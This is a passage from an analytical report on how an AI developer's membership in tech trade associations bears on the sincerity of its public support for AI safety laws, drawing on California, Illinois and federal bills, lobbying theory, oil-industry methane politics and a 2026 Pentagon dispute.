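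Press coverage of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, reported both Anthropic's membership in an association that opposed the bill and the company's own position. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to give reasonable assurance that the models would not cause catastrophic harm. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill. But he treated Anthropic separately because it had published a letter offering support if legislators made extensive changes. He called this the nearest thing to industry support, while reporting that safety groups were disappointed by how much the letter would have weakened the bill. He gave Anthropic some credit despite its membership in TechNet, but the changes it requested limited how much.

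Public credit for supporting a law also doesn't show that a company is sincere, because an insincere company has reason to support a popular law if customers reward it. Volkswagen's green lobbying in 2021 was probably sincere, but it also benefited the company, which was about to sell a lot of electric cars.

### What silence implies

In the simplest economic models of disclosure, listeners assume that anyone who stays silent has bad news, because anyone with good news would report it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not, but many of the players who had to guess it were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Legislators have a chance to learn because they deal with the same companies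 every session, whereas most consumers never find out what a silent company wanted.

People are more suspicious when someone openly declines to take sides. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports eleven experiments with 4,383 participants. In the first, a public figure refused to give an opinion on a divisive issue such as abortion, and participants guessed the figure's real view on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative). They assumed that the figure secretly disagreed with the audience, guessing 1.11 on average when the audience was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative.

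This distrust disappeared when the speaker seemed genuinely moderate or had no audience to impress. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) describes more recent research at the University of Virginia that found a harsher reaction, in which people judged those who claimed neutrality to be about as immoral as those on the opposing side.

A developer that declares itself neutral on a safety bill could therefore lose the trust of both the bill's sponsors and fellow members of its association, because each group may suspect it of quietly agreeing with the other. These experiments mostly concerned individuals and moral controversies, so the effect may be weaker for a company taking a neutral position on a technical bill.

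Silence in an association is more ambiguous than silence in a laboratory experiment, because speaking up can annoy other members. A developer that mildly favours a bill may stay silent if it wants those members' help on tax or copyright. Silence is therefore better evidence that a member does not want the bill very much than that it opposes the bill.

Open dissent by some members makes the silence of the others more informative. Suppose an association of ten companies opposes a bill. Six members oppose it, two support it and two do not care. If all ten keep quiet, an outsider who knows only these totals should give each a 60% chance of opposing the bill. If the two supporters speak out, that chance rises to 75% for each of the other eight.

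Associations encourage outsiders to treat members' silence as consent. After Anthropic left ITI over the chip bills, an ITI spokesperson said that "our membership is aligned" against the bills (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*). The remaining members included Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. Nvidia sells the chips in question and has an obvious reason to object. The statement is weaker evidence of Google's and OpenAI's positions, since ITI benefits from appearing united and neither company had to sign anything.

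### How well the airline results apply to AI

Toenshoff expected real reactions to be smaller than those in her survey, because her participants made hypothetical choices moments after reading about the lobbying. AI users have since faced a real choice, though over a military contract rather than lobbying. In late February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later.

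Removals of OpenAI's ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295% in a day, and downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51%, according to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Yet ChatGPT had only about 2% fewer daily American users than a week earlier, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. Some people will switch when they can blame a particular company, but most ChatGPT users did not. Those who switched may not have studied the details, since, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI similar to the ones Anthropic wanted.

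Businesses, rather than consumers, are also the main source of revenue for these companies. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's business revenue overtook its consumer revenue the same year. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that corporate buyers' complaints in June were about cost and that some buyers were considering cheaper models. Those buyers may still care about a supplier's politics.

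Toenshoff classed SAP, which sells software to businesses, as not consumer-facing, and Anthropic looks more like SAP than like an airline. Even so, companies that are not consumer-facing took greener positions than their associations in 63% of cases. She suggests that investors and employees also put pressure on companies, although her experiment did not test this. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it will soon have more investors to consider.

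Legislators differ most from the people in the survey because they see much more of the lobbying. Pluribus News reported that a California Senate analysis of SB 1047 counted supporters and opponents, with more than 150 organisations and individuals against the bill. Meta, Microsoft and Google also sent lawmakers long letters of their own, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. The public learned even less about most other bills because technology lobbying groups seldom aired their concerns about California's AI proposals outside Sacramento, KQED found.

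A legislator who wonders whether a developer agrees with its association can ask the developer privately, so an association hides its members' views from the public better than from legislators. A private answer is weaker evidence than public dissent, however, because fellow members never hear it.

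## Staying in and arguing from within

Members of an association can usually seek changes to its letters before legislators read them. A developer that disagrees can privately comment on drafts, talk to other members before a committee call or ask the staff to take no position on a bill. This lets it keep its seat and its allies and avoid a public quarrel. Committee discussions are private, so most of the evidence on what this achieves comes from theory and from other industries.

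### Voice and the threat to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers and members disappointed by an organisation can leave (exit) or press it to change (voice). Exit is all or nothing, and managers learn from it that something is wrong but not what. Voice gives them more information and can range from a mild complaint to a revolt, but it takes effort and may fail.

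Hirschman argued that voice is more effective when backed by a believable threat to leave, because managers pay more attention to a member they might lose. But voice can weaken if leaving is too easy. His example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries. Loyalty, by which he meant attachment to the organisation, keeps such people in place long enough to argue. A loyal member's threat to leave can be especially effective because others know the member would rather stay.

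Some organisations affect people who have left them. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives in a town that depends on the public ones, and a developer that resigns from an association must still obey the laws the association helped to shape. Hirschman thought this could justify staying in an organisation that was getting worse, but he also saw how easily people deceive themselves with this reasoning. American officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in President Johnson's administration believing they were restraining it. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters and expected their objections without having to answer them. A developer whose lobbyist objects to every association letter on AI safety could end up in the same position.

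A developer's threat to leave is also weaker than it may look. Judging by BSA's accounts, an association could usually survive the loss of one member's dues. It may worry more about embarrassment, because a well-known company's resignation attracts reporters and spoils the appearance of unity. But the threat works only if the association believes it, and the association has less reason to believe it when the developer depends on its help.

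### Why large firms join and pay

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why such dependence is common. If an association defeats a tax, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that paid nothing. Each firm would therefore prefer to let the others pay. Olson saw two main ways around this. An association can offer members-only benefits, such as services or information, and use the money these bring in to lobby. Or one firm may be so large that its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost, so it pays even if smaller firms do not.

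*The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (Hansen, Mitchell and Drope, 2005) tests how well this theory fits corporate behaviour. If the theory were right, firms in industries with a few dominant companies should be more politically active, because they can share the work more easily and notice more readily when one of them doesn't contribute. Earlier studies had mostly found no such relationship. Using 1999 and 2000 data on the Fortune 1000 and the largest foreign investors in the United States, the paper also found little support for the theory, although 66% of the firms were politically active.

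Hansen and colleagues' explanation was that firms also want things from government that benefit only themselves, such as a contract or relief from a particular regulatory action. Firms that lobbied spent over $1 million each on average, while average donations through political action committees, which give to candidates, were about $150,000. The researchers thought this difference made sense because lobbying is easier to connect to a specific benefit. They measured firms' own political spending, not their association dues, so the study is only indirect evidence of why companies join associations. Still, it suggests that a large developer will seek company-specific benefits on its own and judge an association by what it adds.

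Terry Moe, a political scientist, argued in *The Organization of Interests* (1980) that members who join for the services will probably stay whatever the association lobbies for, so its leaders can ignore their politics. He added that some small members pay dues because they overestimate how much difference they make. A large member has more influence because its contribution matters and it can bargain over how the leaders use it. On Moe's reasoning, a frontier developer would have most influence if its dues were large and it clearly cared more about the policy than about the services.

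### How far one member can move a position

Suppose an association's position on AI rules can fall anywhere from 0 (no rules) to 10 (strict rules). One developer wants 8 and every other member wants 2. If the association adopts the average of these views, weighted by influence, and the developer has a share *w* of the influence, then:

*position = 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w*

| Developer's share of influence | Association's position |
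|---|---|
| None, because it has left | 2.0 |
| One eightieth | 2.1 |
| One tenth | 2.6 |
| One fifth | 3.2 |
| Two thirds | 6.0 |

If influence were split equally among ITI's 80 members, each would have very little. A frontier developer probably has more than an equal share on AI, because it knows more about the subject than most members. But OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were also in ITI, and they know about it too.

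Persuading other members is more effective than outweighing them. Suppose an association's position is the average of its members' positions, weighted by influence, and a developer with a tenth of the influence wants 8 while the others want 2. Persuading the others to move from 2 to 3 would raise the association's position from 2.6 to 3.5. Doubling the developer's influence would raise it to only 3.2, as would adding a second developer with the same position and a tenth of the influence.

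The example also shows why threatening to leave may not work. The other members want 2 and would get exactly that if the developer left, so on this issue alone they should be glad to see it go. The threat works only if they would lose something else, such as its dues or prestige. If they valued its membership as much as one point on the scale, they would move to 3.0 at most to keep it.

Staying can even backfire if the developer's membership makes the association more persuasive. Suppose legislators start at 6 and move a quarter of the way towards the association's position. They end at 5.0 if the developer has left and the association is at 2, and at 5.15 if the developer has stayed and moved the association to 2.6. But if the developer's money and reputation make legislators move 30% of the way instead, they end at about 4.98, slightly worse than if it had left. One member among dozens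 will rarely add that much influence, so on these numbers staying usually helps a little. The risk is greatest for a company known for caring about safety, because its name adds more credibility to a letter against safety rules.

Voting rules can matter more than any of these numbers. If an association requires consensus, one objector can stop it from taking a position. A developer that wants 8 might then keep a powerful opponent out of the debate on a bill, which would help it far more than a move from 2.0 to 2.6. But any other member can block a position too, so the developer could not get the association to support the bill.

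Few associations seem to apply consensus this strictly, and ITI did not do so on the chip bills. A member that objects to a letter staff wrote under a settled policy, such as support for preemption, has to reopen the policy itself. A member that blocks other members too often can expect them to block it in return.

### What kept oil companies quiet about methane

The best evidence on members who disagree in private comes from the American oil and gas industry. In *Breaking ranks*, Drahos (2025) studied the industry's response to federal limits on methane, a greenhouse gas that escapes during oil and gas production and transport. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed rules for new facilities in 2016, under President Obama. The Trump administration rescinded them and the Biden administration restored them, so Drahos could follow the industry's position on much the same policy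 under three presidents.

The study draws on 71 confidential interviews between 2022 and 2024, including 13 with senior people at oil and gas companies and 15 with people at trade associations. The others were with investors, campaigners, officials, scientists and other specialists. Drahos compared their accounts with public statements and with thousands of pages of internal documents from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main association, and four large companies. A congressional inquiry had released the documents.

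Under Obama the industry appeared united. Its associations and more than thirty individual companies opposed the rules or asked for weaker ones, and the largest companies either backed their associations or stayed silent. A few companies wanted federal rules but argued for them only inside the associations or in private talks with officials. One executive recalled, "We weren't going to take on API."

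Part of the reason was the fear of losing standing with fellow members. Companies that supported even individual provisions came under pressure from other chief executives, and associations left them out of meetings. One executive said that many in the industry regarded those who broke ranks as "heretics". Another compared their company, which later supported the rules publicly, to a cousin nobody would have missed at a holiday meal. Companies also need their peers' support on other issues. A developer that pushed hard on AI safety might double its influence on a safety bill but lose half its influence on copyright.

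Other companies kept quiet to preserve the coalition. They expected to need a united industry in later fights and thought governments would find a divided one easier to defeat. This motive differs from self-protection, since a company might hold back even if nobody would punish it for speaking. One company official said that members should not lightly go off on their own, and that the aim was to keep the coalition together while moving its position towards the company's.

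Companies also feared that supporting a modest rule would lead to a harsher one, which Drahos calls precipitation risk. The 2016 rules covered only new facilities, but they obliged the EPA to regulate the much larger number of existing ones. One executive called them "the camel's nose under the tent". Some companies sincerely opposed the rules because of this fear, whereas others wanted the rules but opposed them because they worried about their standing.

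A safety-focused developer may worry less than an oil company about getting more regulation than it asked for, since it says it wants strict rules. But it could still fear a badly drafted law, or one that a hostile legislature later extended to matters unrelated to catastrophe. Other members of the association will certainly raise this concern, because a disclosure duty for the largest models can become a licensing scheme for many more models.

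The private supporters do not seem to have changed API's position in those years. They may have softened a few sentences, which interviews held years later could easily miss. Pressure for change grew under Trump, when twelve companies, including ExxonMobil, BP and Shell, publicly supported federal regulation. An executive said the dispute between the large companies and the smaller producers "almost broke up API". The industry's associations still backed deregulation almost unanimously.

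API endorsed federal regulation in 2021. By then the Democrats controlled Congress and could restore the rules with a simple majority, and the industry's legal challenges to the EPA's authority had failed. API's internal documents and public statements show that it partly wanted a "seat at the table" with the new administration. Investors had also spent years pressing companies to support regulation. If some of the world's largest oil companies could not shift their association until the law was nearly certain, a single AI developer is unlikely to shift its own by argument alone.

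The interviews are open to doubt because a company that stayed silent in 2015 has reason to say, once regulation has become respectable, that it privately supported it. Drahos reduced this problem by using several kinds of source, and a former EPA official confirmed that companies' private positions under Trump generally matched their public ones. The companies supported some kind of federal rule, but it is unclear how strict a rule they would have accepted.

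Members of technology associations have less in common than members of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which could weaken both their support for regulation and their opposition to it. Oil companies sell similar products and share a reputation, so the large ones wanted rules that would restrain the industry's worst polluters. TechNet has more than 100 members and SIIA has nearly 400, including digital publishers, according to CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026). A publisher has less reason to fear that a careless AI developer will damage its reputation. But it would pay nothing to comply with a law that covered only frontier developers, so it might not mind if the association stayed out of the debate.

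### What membership returned to Anthropic

A developer also stays in an association because it may need the association's help later. Anthropic needed a lot of help in its 2026 dispute with the Defense Department over limits on military use. The department designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws that the government had rarely or never used against an American company. Anthropic had to challenge one designation in a federal district court in California and the other in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

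CCIA, ITI, SIIA and TechNet filed four joint briefs on its side, two in the California court (13 March and 16 June) and two in the D.C. Circuit (16 March and 22 April). Other groups helped separately or not at all. The D.C. Circuit's docket, reproduced to August 2026 in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*, lists no brief from BSA, NetChoice or CTA. Kelcie Lee (2026) reported in *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech* that NetChoice and CTA had made no statement on the dispute as of late May.

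| Association | Letter to the government on 4 March | Brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA, SIIA and TechNet | Signed the joint letter | Yes, with ITI |
| ITI | Sent its own | Yes, with CCIA, SIIA and TechNet |
| BSA | Signed the joint letter | None |
| Chamber of Progress | Did not sign the joint letter | Yes, with civil-liberties groups |
| ACT, an association of app developers | Did not sign the joint letter | Yes, on its own |
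| NetChoice and CTA | Made no statement | None |

Disapproval probably doesn't explain why BSA stayed out of the court case, since it had signed the letter and Microsoft, its largest source of dues, backed Anthropic in court. NetChoice and CTA had both praised President Trump's AI framework and may not have wanted a fight with him. But TechNet and ITI had endorsed Senator Cruz's similarly light-touch framework, and they still went to court against the administration.

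CCIA and the three other associations made a narrow argument in their first California brief. They said the department had turned a contract dispute into a security finding without following the procedure that Congress laid down. The council that normally reviews supply-chain threats had produced only three exclusion orders since 2018, all against one company and its affiliate. The associations wrote that they had not come to defend Anthropic's contract positions or "to opine on the merits of any particular AI safety restriction", and they accepted that the department could buy from whichever companies met its terms.

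The associations also argued from their members' interests. Many members had built Claude into products they sold to the government, or had used it to build them, and did not know whether they would have to rebuild those products. In the June brief, TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI (2026) wrote that the harm fell on the whole industry, "not just Anthropic", and that their members had their own free-speech rights to protect. In The App Association's *ACT Urges District Court to Grant Injunction* (2026), ACT's president also complained of uncertainty, asking what a ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic meant.

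The associations might have done less for a company that belonged to none of them. Anthropic is publicly a member of TechNet and ITI, and both took part. Still, most of the evidence points to a shared principle. Chamber of Progress supported Anthropic alongside FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute and the First Amendment Lawyers Association (2026), none of which is a technology trade association. The docket also lists former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians on Anthropic's side. ITI supported Anthropic even though OpenAI, another member, had just made its own deal with the Pentagon and stood to gain from a rival's exclusion, which would have made the choice harder for an association that was only looking after a member.

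The associations' help was still valuable. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, weighing the department's wartime needs against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Two weeks later the four associations filed another brief there, more than twice as long as their first. TechNet said it set out the effects on the broader technology sector. Anthropic could have made the same claim, but judges had more reason to believe it from associations that included its competitors.

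The courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation before her as unconstitutional retaliation, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other 2–1. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. These results don't show how much the associations' briefs mattered.

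CCIA held the same position after the defeat. Its lawyer Burke Kappler warned in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the government could now treat ordinary contract terms as a security threat. The majority had held that a supplier's conduct could make it a risk, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion by "nefarious actors".

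The associations defended Anthropic's right to limit how customers use its models without endorsing the limits. That is useful to a safety-focused developer, since such contract terms are one way it can prevent misuse. But every government contractor had something to lose on this issue, so the support is little evidence that the associations would help Anthropic get a law on catastrophic risk passed, which many of their members oppose.

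This kind of help also weakens a member's voice while it lasts. In June, when ITI was asking a judge to rule for Anthropic, a threat by Anthropic to leave would have been hard to believe. Anthropic did leave in September, less than two weeks after Judge Lin's decision and while the D.C. Circuit case was still undecided, so its dependence on ITI did not keep it in the association permanently.

### What a member can realistically win

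A softer letter is the easiest concession to win. Association staff who want to keep members happy can drop a claim that a bill would destroy the industry, or praise the bill's purpose before criticising its details. The other members give up almost nothing, and the softer wording may change little, because a legislator counting opponents will still include the association.

Amendments are worth more, but they depend on whose concerns the association adopts. A developer can press the association to oppose a bill only if the sponsor won't fix particular clauses, and can try to keep the main safety duty off the list of things to remove. It can also suggest changes that reduce other members' costs, such as a threshold that limits the bill to developers of the largest models. Such changes can make a bill easier to pass without weakening its protection against catastrophe. ITI's support for more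 funding for federal AI testing and export-control staff suggests that associations will accept measures the government pays for.

The best realistic outcome is for the association to stay neutral. This is most likely when a bill affects few members, those members disagree with each other, and the association has not yet taken a public position. A narrow bill on frontier models can meet the first condition but may fail the second if OpenAI, Google and Meta all want the association to oppose it, since members with no stake will tend to defer to those that have one. Members may also oppose a narrow bill because they expect a wider one to follow, as the oil companies did.

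Active support is much less likely. API's experience suggests that a broad association supports new regulation mainly when it expects regulation anyway and wants to influence the details.

Toenshoff's experiment suggests that a developer gets no public credit for what it wins from an association in private. The developer may reasonably decide that a neutral association matters more than the credit. If private argument fails, it can warn the association that it will publish its own letter. Other members may find this warning easier to believe than a threat to resign, because the developer could publish the letter and still keep the association's help on other issues.

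## Dissenting in public while remaining a member

A member that cannot change an association's letter can publish its own, which gives legislators two documents to compare. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic publicly disagreed with associations or rival developers in seven disputes over AI policy. It departed from an association's documented position in only some of these. In the others, it opposed another developer or a group of companies that had signed a letter.

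### SB 1047 and a hesitant verdict

California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed it, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death or damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

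TechNet opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and several other groups, including the R Street Institute, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, calling it "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after late changes, according to R Street's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*. OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government.

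Anthropic's position changed over the summer. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Its requests included making the state wait until harm had occurred before suing and dropping a proposed new agency. Legislators accepted several of the requests in mid-August. On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Both houses passed the bill the following week. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it applied strict standards to the largest models regardless of how people used them.

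The August letter was well timed, because nobody knew what Newsom would do. But its wording was weak, because Amodei assessed the bill favourably without asking Newsom to sign it. A developer that privately hoped for a veto could have sent the same letter at little risk. A year later Amodei told KQED that the company had had "mixed feelings" about the bill, because the tests it required could soon have become outdated.

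Some critics blame Anthropic for the July letter more than they credit it for the August one. They argue that firm support from a leading developer would have improved the bill's chances, and that Anthropic instead used its influence to weaken the bill. Anthropic's defenders reply that the original bill could not have become law and that the changes gave a weaker version a chance. The veto did not settle the dispute, since the weaker version failed too.

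### The federal moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, giving the associations the preemption they wanted. On 30 May Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic had been urging members of Congress to vote against the bill. His sources were two people familiar with the lobbying, and Anthropic declined to comment.

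At that point Anthropic was dissenting in private, and the public knew only through a leak. Amodei made the position public on 5 June in a *New York Times* article, where he called the moratorium "too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency standard. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, governors, state attorneys general and state legislators had objected to it, and a later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed.

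Anthropic faced backlash mainly from the White House. Albergotti reported that officials there complained about its lobbying and its hiring of former Biden administration staff, at a time when most technology companies were trying to win the administration's favour. He thought the lobbying would probably make little difference, since the moratorium faced major obstacles anyway, but that it might help the company recruit researchers who saw the company as principled. If he was right about recruitment, a company that cared only about hiring would also have had some reason to lobby as Anthropic did.

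### SB 53, with Anthropic and TechNet on opposite sides

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for recommendations on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on their report. The new bill relied on disclosure and prescribed no particular safety tests.

Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The bill defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours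 if lives are in imminent danger. The bill protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers.

On 5 September 2025, a week before the legislative deadline, Wiener narrowed the bill. He removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A Politico headline credited "apparent input from OpenAI, others". New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that the state's legislature had passed in June, allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

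Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after these changes. KQED described it as the first large AI company to do so. Three days later, the Assembly committee published its analysis with this line-up:

| Position | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Support | Anthropic, unions, AI safety groups, children's and privacy groups, the University of California |
| Oppose | Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the "Business Software Association" (apparently BSA), the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a Los Angeles business federation |
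| Oppose unless amended | TechNet, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Insights Association |

Anthropic was the only frontier developer among more than 50 supporters. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta are not listed as supporters or opponents. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments, but TechNet discussed the 5 September version in its letter, so its opposition was current.

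Anthropic was probably still a member of TechNet, as it had been in August 2024.

TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote jointly to welcome the recent changes to the bill and ask for more. Most of their requests would have made the bill less demanding, and on several points Anthropic wanted the opposite.

| Issue | What SB 53 did | What TechNet and its allies wanted | What Anthropic said |
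|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Put the main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million | Coverage based on a model's risk, whatever the developer's size | Praised the exemption for smaller companies, but warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models |
| Disclosure | Allowed redactions if developers justified them | No duty to disclose trade secrets or to justify leaving them out | Wanted more detail about tests and safeguards |
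| Incidents | Set a 15-day deadline | More flexibility while a company investigates | Supported the deadline |
| Whistleblowers | Added protections for staff who work on catastrophic risk | Reliance on existing law | Supported the new protections |
| Penalties | Allowed up to $1 million per violation | At least 60 days to correct a breach, and a focus on material failures | Supported monetary penalties |

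The associations departed from this pattern on coverage, where they asked for a wider law. They pointed out that a small company can build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom had made a similar criticism of SB 1047, and his expert group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The argument has merit, but it also suited the associations, because a bill that covered small companies would have attracted more opponents.

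Anthropic agreed with the associations that a federal law would be better than a "patchwork" of state laws, and used their word for it. It supported SB 53 because AI was advancing faster than Congress was acting. TechNet's opposition to the bill was therefore compatible with Anthropic's general views, and only Anthropic's endorsement of a specific bill showed where the two disagreed.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

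### Whether Anthropic named the association

Anthropic's endorsement does not mention TechNet, CCIA or any other opponent of the bill. The only industry body it mentions is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic cites as a place where developers already share safety research. Anthropic's letter of support to the legislature does not mention TechNet either, and TechNet's joint letter, as the committee quoted it, does not mention Anthropic. Both names appear in the committee's analysis, a few pages apart, but readers could not learn from it that Anthropic belonged to TechNet.

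How much the omission matters depends on the audience. Wiener and his staff could see that Anthropic and TechNet disagreed, and could ask about it. Wiener seemed persuaded by Anthropic, telling KQED that it could be hard to know where many AI companies would stand on safety but "Never Anthropic". However, he was trying to pass a bill and had reason to be generous to its only large corporate supporter. A legislator who had not followed the bill might have assumed that TechNet's letter spoke for its members, including Anthropic.

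Fellow members would have known what Anthropic was doing. Leaving TechNet's name out of its endorsement of SB 53 spared them embarrassment and probably preserved some of Anthropic's standing, but it also made the endorsement a weaker signal. A sentence saying that TechNet did not speak for Anthropic on the bill would have taken no real staff time but lost a good deal of goodwill, so an insincere member would have been reluctant to write it.

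Anthropic mostly kept to this practice later, criticising policies, bills and arguments but not the associations that promoted them. The clear exception came in September 2026, when Anthropic criticised ITI and, Axios reported, cut ties with it.

There may be good reasons for the restraint. A company that attacks an association by name invites the association to answer, and a quarrel between lobbyists could distract from the bill. Anthropic might also have asked TechNet privately to soften its position. TechNet's position, "oppose unless amended", was milder than Chamber of Progress's. But CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce also took milder positions, so TechNet's is poor evidence that Anthropic had any effect.

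### Two Illinois bills

Anthropic and OpenAI next disagreed over Illinois SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026 as a step towards consistent national standards. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that developers should remain accountable as well as transparent.

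This was a disagreement between two developers, not a departure from an association's position. It is still some evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because the shield from lawsuits would have protected Anthropic too, and a legislator would expect a company to welcome that protection. Narrow self-interest explains rejecting the shield less easily than it explains endorsing disclosure rules the company already follows. But a developer that thought its rivals were more likely to cause a disaster might also reject it.

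Illinois later enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires an independent third party to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). California had removed a similar requirement from SB 53 eight months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315 before it passed in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

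The two companies endorsed the bill against the wishes of the White House. President Trump had warned states six months earlier not to regulate AI (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). At the signing, Pritzker blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The bill passed with broad support, so endorsing it probably carried little risk of subjecting either company to a law that would otherwise have failed.

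### The June 2026 statement on preemption

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The company also wanted independent safety tests for the most powerful models (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). Rozen noted that Anthropic would need President Trump's support for this, despite their dispute over military use.

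Anthropic set a condition for preemption, that the federal law be "rigorous," rather than rejecting it. The strength of its dissent depends on how much "rigorous" rules out, since an association could accept the same wording and then describe a light federal law as rigorous.

The statement does not seem to have harmed Anthropic's relations with its associations. Within a week, ITI had cited an Anthropic project approvingly in the Senate and joined three other associations in another court brief supporting the company. Either the associations did not take the disagreement seriously, or they had come to accept a member that spoke for itself. Both explanations suggest that public dissent of this kind harms a large member less than the oil companies in Drahos's study feared.

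In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which gave outsiders a better idea of what the company would accept. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a dangerous model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and one described the reaction as "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the episode put a company with a reputation for promoting safety "on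 the defensive".

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company wrote the draft for a few congressional offices that had asked what its proposals might look like as a bill. He said it left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately want. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a circulated bill is a request and not a full wish list, but thought this made matters worse because it meant Anthropic was content with a compromise he considered unacceptable.

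The draft does not contradict the June statement outright, since Anthropic had always been willing to accept preemption in exchange for a federal law. But it shows why a general statement about preemption is weaker evidence than a position on specific legislative text. In June, only Anthropic knew how little it would accept in return. By September, Congress had still not agreed on a national framework, so no vote had tested the company's condition.

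### The open-weights letter

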